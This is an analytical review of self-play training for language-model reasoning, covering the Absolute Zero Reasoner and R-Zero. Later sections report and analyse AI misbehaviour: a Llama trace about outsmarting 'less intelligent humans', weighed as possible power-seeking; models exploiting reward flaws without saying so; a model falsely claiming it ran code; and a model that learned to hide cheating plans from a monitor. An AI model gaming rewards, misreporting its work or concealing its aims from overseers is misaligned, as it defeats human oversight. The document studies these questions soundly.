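Several additions didn't help. One required the proposer to build a new program out of earlier ones, so that problems would grow harder as programs accumulated. The proposer often wrote a program that returned the earlier program's result unchanged, which met the requirement without making the problem harder. Asking the solver to predict which error a faulty program would raise made no noticeable difference either.

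Zhao and colleagues also tried deleting comments from the proposed programs, because the comments often gave the solver hints by explaining the code. Performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the hints had made some otherwise impossible problems solvable. If so, the solve rate depends on the hints as well as the program, and a proposer can make a problem easier by explaining the program better or by simplifying it.

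### What "zero data" means

The paper's subtitle, "Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data", describes only the reinforcement learning stage of training. In that stage, AZR uses no human-written problems, answers or worked solutions, whereas the models it was compared with used between 2,000 and 484,000 examples.

The "zero" in the name doesn't cover pretraining. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News objected that AZR starts from Qwen2.5, which had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Another replied that everyone now takes this first stage for granted and that the interesting work is in what follows. Both points are fair, but the objection matters for the larger claim that models could escape the limits of human data. AZR can write a problem about dynamic programming because its base model was trained on text about it. The coder model's results also show how much the starting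 model matters. It began 3.6 points behind the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead after the same kind of self-play.

Zhao and colleagues also designed everything around the model, including the three task types, the checks, the rewards and the prompts, which give advice on what makes a puzzle hard. When they filled the initial buffer with human-written problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, coding scores started higher but levelled off at about the same point as without them, and mathematics scores ended lower. The system therefore didn't need human-written examples at the start of self-play, but the experiment didn't test whether it needed human text in pretraining.

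Zhao and colleagues have since narrowed the wording of the claim. The preprint's abstract describes learning "without relying on any external data". The NeurIPS version changes this to "any external human or distillation data" (distillation means training on another model's outputs). However, the NeurIPS abstract still describes AZR as trained "entirely without external data", and later systems have kept the label, including *J-Zero* (2026), which has "zero data" in its title.

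In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested a much more literal version of the idea, starting with two networks that had random weights. One wrote programs in a minimal programming language, and the other learned to predict the bytes those programs printed. Neither network trained on any human text. The program writer soon found programs that print recognisable patterns, such as the Fibonacci sequence. With more computing time, the predictor became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, none of which it had trained on.

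Even this experiment used some natural data, because the researchers chose training settings partly by how well the network predicted samples of web text and DNA. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in AZR's main models. Cowsik and colleagues separate general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about the particular world that produced the data. Self-play can supply the patterns, but they accept that the facts have to come from contact with that world. AZR's base models had learned many such facts, as well as Python, before self-play began.

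## What training the proposer changed

Two groups have studied the effect of AZR's learnability reward. Zhao and colleagues ran the system with and without proposer training, and Chae and colleagues retrained two of the models to see how the problems and answers changed.

### Training only the solver

Zhao and colleagues ran the comparison on the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which scored 39.8 overall before self-play. The full system raised this to 46.8. A version that still wrote every problem but was updated only on its answers as solver reached 45.4, so about four-fifths of the gain came without any reward for writing problems. The 1.4-point difference was mostly in mathematics, where the full system led by 2.4 points, compared with 0.4 in coding. About four more correct answers on the AIME exams would produce the mathematics gap.

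The untrained proposer still changed during the run, because it shared its weights with the solver. Its prompts also kept drawing examples from a growing store of problems. Two other papers report a harsher test, in which the proposer never changes. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to call software tools, freezing the proposer lowered performance by 2.1 points. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports a consistent drop across models and benchmarks, and explains that a frozen proposer's questions stop getting harder, so the solver soon has little left to learn from them.

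Training the proposer therefore seems to help, but only a little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere when one network learns both, which would hide some of the benefit. The reward can also have only a limited effect, because the proposer is already prompted to write hard problems and unrewarded ones still enter the store.

### More complicated programs

Zhao and colleagues tracked four measures of the proposed programs, and all four rose during training although none was part of the reward. Two measured how complicated the programs were. The cognitive complexity score adds points for loops and branches, especially nested ones, and the Halstead metric is based on counts of the operators and values in the code. The other two measured variety. One was the number of edits that would turn a program's grammatical structure into that of the examples in the prompt, and the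 other was how rare the program's output was among all outputs so far.

The reward probably contributed to the rise in complexity, since complicated programs are harder to trace and the proposer earns more when the solve rate is low. But the prompt also contains instructions to use long chains of steps and to write programs unlike the examples. Complicated programs that enter the store can also become examples for later ones. Without the same measurements from the solver-only version, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the reward.

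The rise in measured variety may also overstate how much the problems differ. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which problems differ on the surface but repeat the same content. For example, a loop and a recursive function that both add up a list have very different structures but pose much the same puzzle. Longer programs also take more edits to turn into one another, so a measure that doesn't correct for length can rise just because the programs get longer.

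Some of the complexity the proposer added was unnecessary. In induction tasks, the solver rewrites a proposed program from examples of what it does, so the two versions can be compared directly. The proposer's version scored 0.27 points higher for cognitive complexity on average. A simple branch adds one point, so the difference is equivalent to roughly one unnecessary branch in every four programs. Zhao and colleagues say the proposer often makes code look more convoluted, but the gap is small and can be explained by the prompts, since only the proposer is told to aim for difficulty.

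One proposal printed in the paper is complicated without being deep. In the proposer's description, the problem needs "deep algorithmic reasoning" and the program rebuilds a matrix from a jumbled list. The code actually fills the matrix using only each cell's position and the list's length. It never reads the items, so any list of 20 items produces the printed output. A later step, which the comments suggest could test for prime numbers, leaves every value unchanged.

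Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding programs directly for complexity, measured by the Halstead metric and by how hard the code is to maintain. In other runs, they rewarded variety, favoring programs that differed from the examples or involved unusual inputs and outputs. They tried four ways of combining these rewards with the original one, and simple addition gave the most stable training. None of the extra rewards brought a clear gain.

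*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found a similar mismatch over nine rounds of self-play with AZR's three task types. Rewards gradually rose, but the estimated amount of learnable structure in the problems fluctuated without a steady trend.

### Testing the problems with a fixed solver

The solver improves during training, so its solve rates over that period can't show whether the problems are getting harder. Chae and colleagues avoided this by testing problems from different stages of training on the same models. They retrained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models with AZR's published code, then collected 800 deduction questions from the 7-billion-parameter run, with an equal number from each sampled stage. The trained model and its base model each answered every question eight times.

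Later questions had lower solve rates and drew longer answers, so the problems had become harder. The trained model also adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty more than the base model did. Difficulty rises in other systems too, including *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions with a search tool. But a low solve rate doesn't show why a question is hard. If a program has twice as many steps, the solver has twice as many chances to make a mistake, even if each step is easy. Chae and colleagues also didn't repeat the test on a version with an untrained proposer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

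Chae and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and zero when it puts all the probability on one. Entropy fell during self-play, as it usually does in RLVR, meaning the model's answers became less varied. It fell more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter run without proposer updates. They think updating both roles doubles the pressure on the network. They suggest adding a reward for higher entropy, though AZR's published settings already include a small one.

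Self-play training left about 45.7 per cent of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model unchanged. It changed more weights than ordinary RLVR and fewer than training on worked solutions. Chae and colleagues attribute this to the model's two roles, but the length of training could also explain it, since Zhao and colleagues say they trained for more steps than usual. The count doesn't show what the changed weights do.

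The most direct test of the learnability reward was to replace it. In place of AZR's 1 − p, Chae and colleagues tried a reward that is highest when half the attempts succeed:

r_propose = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

Under the new rule, which targets a 50 per cent solve rate, a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.25 instead of the 0.875 it earns under AZR's rule, and one solved four times earns 1 instead of 0.5. The change had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2 per cent. R-Zero uses the same target successfully, so the researchers infer that its gains come from other parts of that system.

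The two rewards are more similar than they appear. The solver usually fails all eight attempts at a very hard problem, which then earns nothing under AZR's rule. If the solver's true chance of success is s, the average reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸, which is highest when s is about 0.26. The replacement moved this peak to 0.5. The usual argument for a 50 per cent target comes from GRPO, but AZR uses a different update rule. For both reasons, we might expect the replacement to have a small effect.

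Chae and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that the proposer is "the critical component for improvement". Changing the proposer's reward made little difference to accuracy, and the solver-only model in the original study kept most of the gain.

### Can self-play go beyond the base model?

A model can improve by learning to solve new problems or by more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers often try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 50 per cent for every k. Another model that solves each problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10 per cent, but its pass@100 is almost 100 per cent.

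Chae and colleagues compared their AZR models with the base models on two coding benchmarks and AIME problems. The AZR models did better when k was small, but the base models did slightly better when k was large. This suggests that self-play mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The base models' lead was not statistically significant, so the curves don't show that self-play removed any abilities. They also don't show an exact limit on what self-play can achieve.

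Chae and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the limit. They model each update as multiplying the probability of every possible answer by some weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the weight. AZR trains only on its own samples, so it can't get the missing answer from elsewhere. If the base model gives zero probability to every correct answer to a problem, self-play can never solve it. Letting AZR choose its practice problems doesn't help, because the same rule applies to each problem.

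The conclusion follows from the argument's starting condition, but that condition almost never holds. A language model's final step, called a softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer that fits within the length limit has some chance of appearing. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the source of the argument, makes this point in a revised version. AZR's sampling settings don't cut off unlikely tokens either.

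Chae and colleagues also give a version for answers that are merely very improbable. Each update can increase the combined probability of these answers by at most a fixed factor, so they expect it to remain negligible. But an increase of 2 per cent per step, compounded over the 500 steps in AZR's settings, would turn a chance of one in a million into one in fifty.

The argument is stronger in a practical form. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only after the model has produced it. AZR's solver trains on 192 answers per step, or 96,000 over 500 steps. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would probably never appear, even if every attempt went to the same problem. Training could still make it more likely indirectly, because all answers depend on the same weights, so practice on one problem affects others. The multiplication model leaves out this effect. Easier problems might therefore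 serve as steps towards harder ones, an idea that Sundaram and colleagues test on hard mathematics problems.

Experiments on ordinary RLVR give mixed evidence on whether training lets a model solve problems its base model can't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which Zhao co-wrote, found that base models solved more problems than their trained versions once both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. Wu and colleagues then compared models question by question, with thousands of attempts at most questions. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. On a set of dice problems, the base model solved none with one attempt each and all of them with 8,192, while the trained model solved all of them with 32.

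These comparisons can overstate the base model's ability, because with enough attempts some wrong reasoning will end in the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one in 1,024 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models did better at every k by this measure. Lucky guesses matter much less for coding problems, where a program has to pass tests.

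*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can build new abilities. The researchers trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, so they knew exactly what it had been trained on. One rule turns "ae" into "c", and another turns "bc" into "a". They then used GRPO on problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the network's output limit, rewarding only the correct final letter. The network learned to combine rules, turning "bae" straight into "a". On the 32 hardest test problems, the network solved none before GRPO, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but afterward it solved them reliably with 16.

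The network's earlier training had included the rules behind those combined steps, but not the combined steps themselves. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. These gains occurred even though GRPO also learns only from the model's own samples, which is the condition that Chae and colleagues rely on. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, likewise found that performance improved at every number of attempts and that the agents solved previously unsolved tasks.

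Other recent work finds that gains of this kind are uncommon. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. It also found that 2,000 further training steps could still add some reasoning ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counted a gain as new knowledge only if the base model had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. Few gains met this test. Most gains came from finishing in time or answering more reliably.

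Whether training adds abilities seems to depend on how long it lasts and on what the base model can almost do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of a model's competence. The learnability reward favours problems near that edge, so self-play is a reasonable place to look for new abilities. AZR's pass@k curves are weak evidence of greater reliability rather than new abilities, but they cover only two small models.

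### Harder problems and motives

The test with a fixed solver shows that the proposer became more likely to write harder programs. The reward could have caused this, but so could the examples in the prompt or the solver's updates to the shared weights. Repeating the test on the solver-only version would help separate these causes.

Even if the reward caused the whole shift, the model may not have acquired a motive to improve itself. Its problems could have become steadily harder whether it had learned to help the solver improve or to write long, tangled programs. The difference would be in how much the solver learned from them. The unnecessary branches and the list whose items never matter suggest that the model learned to write tangled programs, but the evidence is weak because the prompt had asked for difficulty.

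Every measurement of the proposer also used problems written in response to such a prompt, so none could show whether it seeks difficulty elsewhere. Researchers could test this by asking AZR models and their base models for an easy quiz, or for ordinary programs with no mention of difficulty. If the AZR models wrote harder quizzes or programs than their base models did, their habits as proposers would have spread beyond that role, though this would still not amount to a general drive to seek difficulty.

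## The trace about outsmarting humans

In one reasoning trace in the paper, from step 132 of the AZR run that started from Llama-3.1-8B, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment", and people have quoted the trace ever since as a warning about self-play. It seems to show what the model was trying to do when it wrote a problem. The measurements so far cover only how hard AZR's problems were and how well the solver did on them.

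### What Zhao and colleagues saw

The full trace has three sentences. In the first, the model plans to design a Python function so "ludicrous and convoluted" that it will "keep machine learning models such as Snippi guessing" and leave "your peers puzzling". The second is the sentence about outsmarting, and the third dedicates the work to "the brains behind the future". The model must have been acting as the proposer, because it is planning a new function that others will find hard.

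People usually leave out the trace's first sentence. Zhao and colleagues print it only in an appendix, and their main text quotes the trace from "The aim is". *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that presents the trace as an example of an "unsafe cognitive pattern", starts its quotation at the same place. Without the first sentence, readers can't tell that the trace is about a puzzle. "These groups" refers back to the models such as Snippi and to "your peers", so the humans are the people who will try to solve the puzzle.

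Zhao and colleagues write that the Llama model produced worrying traces "occasionally", and elsewhere that they saw "several instances". They print one and give no rate. Under their published settings, AZR asks for 192 new problems per step, so the model had written about 25,000 proposals by step 132 and would write 96,000 over the full 500 steps. If the researchers found ten worrying traces in the whole run, that would be about one per 10,000 proposals, but they presumably read only a small fraction of the output, so the true rate could be much higher. They don't say whether the other instances came from the proposer or the solver, or whether any of those mentioned humans.

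The paper also omits the program that followed the trace, so we don't know whether the program ran, how often the solver got it right, or what reward it earned.

Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed how to manage a self-improving system safely, and that their method "still necessitates oversight" even though it needs less human work on problems. They did not claim that the model wanted power.

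### The prompt beside the trace

Zhao and colleagues print a proposer prompt for each of the three task types but don't link the trace to any of them. The deduction prompt is the closest match because it contains the trace's phrase "deduce the output from the input" word for word. The match isn't conclusive, since the abduction prompt also has a line about how hard the output is to predict, apparently swapped with one from the deduction prompt.

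The deduction prompt instructs the model to write a hard, original program as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", who will get the input and have to work out the output. The model must plan what will make its program challenging before writing any code. Much of the trace loosely paraphrases these instructions.

| In the trace | Nearest match in the prompt | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| "Design" a "Python function" | "design a new and unique Python code snippet" | Nothing |
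| "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" | Long multi-step reasoning, complex control flow, creativity | Comic exaggeration |
| "extremely difficult to deduce the output from the input" | "deduce the output from the input", with difficulty as a criterion | "Extremely" |
| "machine learning models such as Snippi" | A "test subject" | Machines as test-takers, and a name for one |
| "your peers puzzling" | A "test subject" | An audience of equals |
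| "outsmart" | An "I.Q. test" | A contest between the setter and the test-takers |
| "less intelligent humans" | An "I.Q. test" | A ranking with humans below machines |
| "the brains behind the future" | Nothing similar | A slogan |

Snippi doesn't seem to be a real system. The model may have made up the name from "snippet", a word that the prompt repeats many times.

The reward's influence is harder to see in the trace. The prompt doesn't mention the reward, so the model could have picked it up only through training. If the model had been describing what the reward favours, we might expect it to plan a puzzle that is hard but solvable, but the trace mentions only difficulty. The deduction prompt also leaves out solvability, whereas the induction prompt specifies that the problem should be "not impossible" for the test subject. The trace therefore matches the prompt where the prompt and the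 reward differ. One trace can't establish much, but this is what we would expect to see if the model were paraphrasing its instructions.

The part about machines happens to be accurate, because the test subject is the same network in its solver role. Zhao and colleagues describe the rewards of the two roles as "mildly adversarial" because one tends to fall when the other rises. No human attempts the problems. The trace probably mentions humans because the prompt's terms "test subject" and "I.Q. test" both suggest a person, and an IQ test ranks people by intelligence. The model itself added the idea that humans belong at the bottom of the ranking.

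### A sign of power-seeking?

In a Chinese-language blog post, *「Reasoning, RLVR」论文*, the writer interprets the trace as showing that the model had set itself the goal of beating humans, and calls this a signal of power-seeking. The writer also thinks that a model that calls humans "less intelligent" may give less weight to their welfare. The writer predicts that such tendencies will grow as models become more capable unless people add human feedback, but notes that this feedback is itself human data, which AZR was meant to do without.

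The effect of training is a better reason for concern than how sinister the words sound. AZR's update applies to the reasoning as well as the program, so if the boast came before a good puzzle, training made similar boasts more likely. Even a bad puzzle could have had this effect. Suppose half of the proposals in a batch crash and score −1, while the other half score 0.4. The average is then −0.3. A working program that the solver never gets right receives 0, which is above average, so it is still reinforced. Since the proposer and solver share the same weights, the habit could spread to other work. Yu and colleagues similarly warn that repeated self-play could amplify unsafe reasoning, although they describe this as a problem with the solver, and the proposer wrote this trace.

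The proposer's reward could also plausibly damage a model's values. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in the discussion *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM* suggested that the proposer might discover problems that are hard because the solver finds them unethical. The solver would then earn reward for solving them anyway. The commenter linked this to emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also start to behave badly on unrelated requests. Nothing in the trace suggests that this had happened, since the planned puzzle was supposed to be hard because its code was convoluted.

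Taken literally, the trace is weak evidence of power-seeking. It describes outsmarting humans in the same sense that someone who sets a hard exam question tries to outsmart the candidates. It contains no plan to gain resources or access, avoid oversight, or do anything beyond writing a function.

The trace also came from Llama, which gained less from AZR than any of the Qwen models did. If the reward had given the model a goal of outsmarting people, the Qwen models should have acquired it at least as strongly, because they had the same reward and prompts and the training changed their scores more. Zhao and colleagues mention worrying traces only from Llama, but they don't say how carefully they looked at the other models, which weakens this argument.

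### A puzzle-setter's bravado?

The Llama model was a base model that Meta had not yet trained as an assistant. AZR's template introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, inserts the instructions, and stops after a marker that opens the assistant's reasoning. The model then writes whatever is likely to come next. Its pretraining text would have included brain-teasers written as dares to the reader, and probably contests for deliberately unreadable code. A boastful challenge is a natural continuation of a page of instructions about fiendish programs and IQ tests.

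The grammar of the trace fits this explanation well. "Design" is a command, "your peers" addresses a reader, and the model never uses the first person, writing "the aim" instead of "my aim". The trace reads like a puzzle competition announcement written for entrants.

Another deduction proposal in the paper, apparently from a Qwen model, also paraphrases the prompt, but in dull language. In it, the function needs at least one input, must give the same result every time, and should "require state tracking across multiple data transformations", and a "subject" will have to deduce the output. Restating the instructions therefore seems to have been a normal way for a proposer to start, and the Llama trace stands out mainly for its tone.

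If this explanation is right, the model was playing a part that the prompt had suggested, and the untrained Llama should produce similar boasts when given the same instructions. The tone could still be harmful in some settings, because a model that readily plays a contemptuous character may do so again when a user gives it a similar cue. But it would still need that cue, which a general drive would not require.

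### A weak model drifting?

A third explanation is that training loosened the model's style. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 10.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems before self-play and 13.2 per cent after, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 0 to 8.5 per cent. Its reasoning was often confused, so a strange sentence from it is less surprising than one from a stronger model.

AZR's rewards don't depend on whether the reasoning is polite or sensible. If a phrase has no effect on the reward, the updates should not, on average, make it more or less common. But each batch is a small sample, so a phrase can become more common because it happened to appear alongside a few successful programs. AZR also has no penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

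The paper includes a harmless example of odd style. The solver's English solution to one deduction task switches to Chinese for a remark that the loop avoids counting the same pair twice, then returns to English and reaches the right answer. The reward is the same in either language, so training doesn't discourage the switch.

In the LessWrong discussion, two participants disagreed about what makes such training risky. One objected to giving an AI so much control over its own training. The other replied that the problem is learning from a reward signal instead of from human data, and that this affects all current reinforcement learning. If the reply is correct, a model rewarded for solving a fixed set of human-written problems could drift in the same way, and we could learn little from the trace about self-play in particular.

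Drift can explain why a strange phrase becomes more common, but not where this one came from, which pretraining and the prompt explain better. The model was therefore most likely imitating a boastful puzzle-setter, and training may have made it do so more often. The trace can be explained without assuming a further aim, though a single trace can't rule one out.

### How far a trace reveals what drives a model

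All of these explanations depend on how closely a model's written reasoning matches whatever produces its behaviour. In AZR the match was sometimes poor, and Zhao and colleagues print an example from the same Llama run. The solver had to predict the output of a program that checks whether a word starts with "code". The word was "cookie", so the correct answer was False. In its reasoning, the model gave one variable the value "codecandide", which appears nowhere in the program. It also decided that the word's first four letters were "code" and that the check had succeeded, which should have led it to answer True. It then answered False, which contradicted its reasoning but would still have earned the full reward.

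A larger AZR model showed the same problem in a more polished form. Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-billion-parameter coder model to solve a well-known puzzle in which one person knows the sum of two numbers and another knows their product. The model explained the program at length, then said that "after detailed analysis or by running the code" it had found the pair 4 and 13. It couldn't run code, and the trace contains no such analysis. Since 4 and 13 is the standard answer, the model had probably seen it in pretraining.

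Studies of stronger models have found similar gaps. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model in six environments, each with a flaw that let it earn reward without doing the work. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of its traces.

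Traces can still be very informative. Also in 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat first. A second model that read these traces caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing such plans, it learned to hide them and kept cheating.

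The two results are compatible. A trace is most useful when the model needs the written reasoning to carry out the behaviour, or when we can compare the words with what the model did next. The OpenAI researchers could check each plan against the code that followed. For the Llama trace, we could check the part about a convoluted function if we had the program, but not the part about less intelligent humans, because it makes no difference to what the program should look like. If AZR's reward had given a model a hidden aim, the Anthropic results suggest that the aim might not appear in its traces, so the plainer traces from the Qwen models don't prove that those models had no such aim.

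The OpenAI result is also a reason for caution about Yu and colleagues' proposal to penalize the unsafe steps in a trace and leave the rest of the reasoning alone. If the boast was just stylistic, the penalty would change the wording and little else. But if it reflected a real aim, the model might keep that aim and stop revealing it in the trace.

### Experiments that could settle it

The simplest experiment is to give the same prompt to the untrained Llama model. Zhao and colleagues did part of this when they used the proposer prompts on the base model to fill AZR's initial store, but those few hundred problems are too few to detect something that appears once in 10,000 responses. At that rate, about 30,000 samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such response, and generating them from a model this small would take little compute. If the boasts were as common before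 training as after, self-play would not be the cause.

A second experiment could remove "test subject" and "I.Q. test" from the prompt but still ask for a difficult program, then compare how often the model mentions rivals or ranks humans. If the boasts disappeared, the test framing probably caused them. If the trained model still wrote about outsmarting humans when asked for an ordinary program, and the base model did not, the power-seeking interpretation would deserve to be taken much more seriously.

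Counting the phrases at each training step would help to separate drift from reward. One run would not be enough, because random drift should make the count rise in some runs and fall in others. A steady rise in every repeated run would suggest that the reward favours the boasts, or something that tends to occur with them.

Researchers could also test whether the boast raises the reward by taking a saved trace, deleting the sentence about outsmarting, and letting the model write the program from there. This would be a better test than comparing the average reward of proposals with and without boasts, because a model might boast more when it already has a difficult program in mind. If the solver did equally well on programs written with and without the sentence, the sentence had no effect on difficulty. If the programs became easier without it, the boast was helping the proposer write hard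 problems. That still wouldn't show that the model cared about beating humans, because any sentence calling for an extremely difficult puzzle might have the same effect.

Nobody appears to have published any of these experiments. Chae and colleagues worked only with Qwen models, and none of their five research questions was about the content of the traces. Yu and colleagues quote the trace without testing it, and the LessWrong participants discussed the training method instead. There also seem to be no published reports of similar traces from other self-play systems. The Llama trace was the only example Yu and colleagues quoted when they wrote about unsafe reasoning in self-play in 2026. Such traces may be rare, or few people may have looked for them. Zhao and colleagues said they were releasing their code, models and logs, so if the logs include the Llama run, researchers could make a first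 count of such traces without any new training.

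## R-Zero and problems without a checker

The Absolute Zero Reasoner always has a reliable answer key because the Python interpreter computes each answer. Most questions in ordinary language come with no program that can do this. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the interpreter with a vote among the solver's own answers, so that a model could practise on mathematics problems written in plain English. The vote is easy to compute but sometimes wrong, and it is wrong more often as the problems get harder.

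### Two copies of one model

R-Zero trains two copies of a base model, one as the proposer and the other as the solver. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps against a fixed solver, then the solver trains for 15 steps on the proposer's problems.

The prompt tells the proposer that it is an expert setter of competition problems and instructs it to write one that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve. As in AZR, both the prompt and the reward encourage difficult problems. The solver attempts the problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which is treated as correct during training. The solve rate p is the share of attempts that match the pseudo-label, so in R-Zero it measures how consistent the solver's answers are.

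The proposer's reward is highest when half the attempts agree. It uses the formula that Chae and colleagues tried in AZR, 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is here the share of attempts that give the most common answer. A penalty for repetition is then subtracted, and the result is kept from falling below 0. Unlike AZR's own reward, this one can be positive even for problems the solver has no hope of solving. The most common answer always appears at least once, so a problem that produces ten different answers in ten attempts still gets 0.2 before the penalty.

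The repetition penalty stops the proposer from writing one good problem over and over. The program groups problems with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every problem in that group. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies, each loses 0.25. Because the comparison uses only wording, the same calculation with a different story could escape the penalty.

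After its five steps, the proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match. The solver trains on them with GRPO, earning 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. Huang and colleagues note that the filter also removes some badly written problems, since answers to an unclear question tend to scatter. But a question with two readings might split the answers five and five, which would earn the proposer the full reward and pass the filter.

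### Why the target is 50 per cent

The solver's reward for one attempt, r, is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of r² is also p. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The same expression equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², so it peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails.

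To connect variance with learning, Huang and colleagues cite a theoretical result about the distance between the current solver and an ideal one, meaning how differently they spread probability over possible answers. Under this result, the distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a fixed training setting. The bound is highest when p is 50 per cent, but it is only a minimum, so it doesn't prove that the solver has the most to learn there.

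GRPO provides a more direct argument, which Yu, Chen and Tan (2026), in *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit*, set out as a theorem. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, and this makes the total size of the update signal the same for every group that contains both right and wrong answers. If two of eight attempts succeed, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58, and their squares add up to 8. If four succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, and their squares again add up to 8. Since a unanimous group gives no signal, the best solve rate is the one most likely to produce a mixed group. For n attempts, the chance of a mixed group is:

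1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of a mixed group also peaks at p = 0.5, but the peak is broad. R-Zero's solver makes five attempts at each problem during training, so the chance is 94 per cent at a solve rate of 0.5, 91 per cent at 0.4 and 76 per cent at 0.25. It drops to 41 per cent at 0.1, so avoiding extreme solve rates matters much more than hitting 0.5 exactly.

Both arguments assume that the marks are correct. When the marks come from a vote, a solve rate of 50 per cent might mean that the solver is right half the time, or that it makes the same mistake half the time.

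### Gains over three rounds

Huang and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two OctoThinker models, which other researchers had made by further pretraining Llama. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The third column is for a solver that practised on problems from an untrained proposer.

| Starting model | Before | Untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
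|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

The Qwen models made most of their gains in the first round. The OctoThinker models gained only two or three points in total, much as Llama gained less than Qwen from AZR. Training the proposer helped the smaller Qwen model most. That model gained 5.5 points in the first round, compared with 1.8 from the untrained proposer's problems. For the other three models, the trained proposer's lead after one round was 0.3 to 1.5 points.

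The smaller Qwen model improved most on problems of medium difficulty. Its score rose from 45.7 to 57.3 per cent on AMC, a set of American school competition problems, but fell from 6.2 to 4.3 per cent on the much harder 2025 AIME. Self-play was also useful preparation for training on human-labelled problems. When Huang and colleagues added that training, the model scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on those problems alone.

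Other researchers have reproduced the improvement in mathematics. In the tests for *J-Zero*, R-Zero raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 4.1 points and the larger one's by 5.8. The gains outside mathematics are less certain. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, Huang and colleagues report that the smaller model improved from 37.4 to 55.5 per cent. *J-Zero* reports almost the same final score, 55.6, but a score of 51.7 before R-Zero training. Most of the 18-point gain is therefore probably due to how the original model's answers were produced or scored, for example whether they were in the expected format.

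### When the majority is wrong

The problems got harder with each round. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver saved after the first round scored 59 per cent on the first round's problems, 53 per cent on the second's and 47 per cent on the third's. Over the same rounds, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

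In a second check, covering four rounds, the researchers used Google's Gemini to grade the labels. They also trained a version of R-Zero in which one network played both roles, as in AZR. All figures in this table are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks: mathematics score | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
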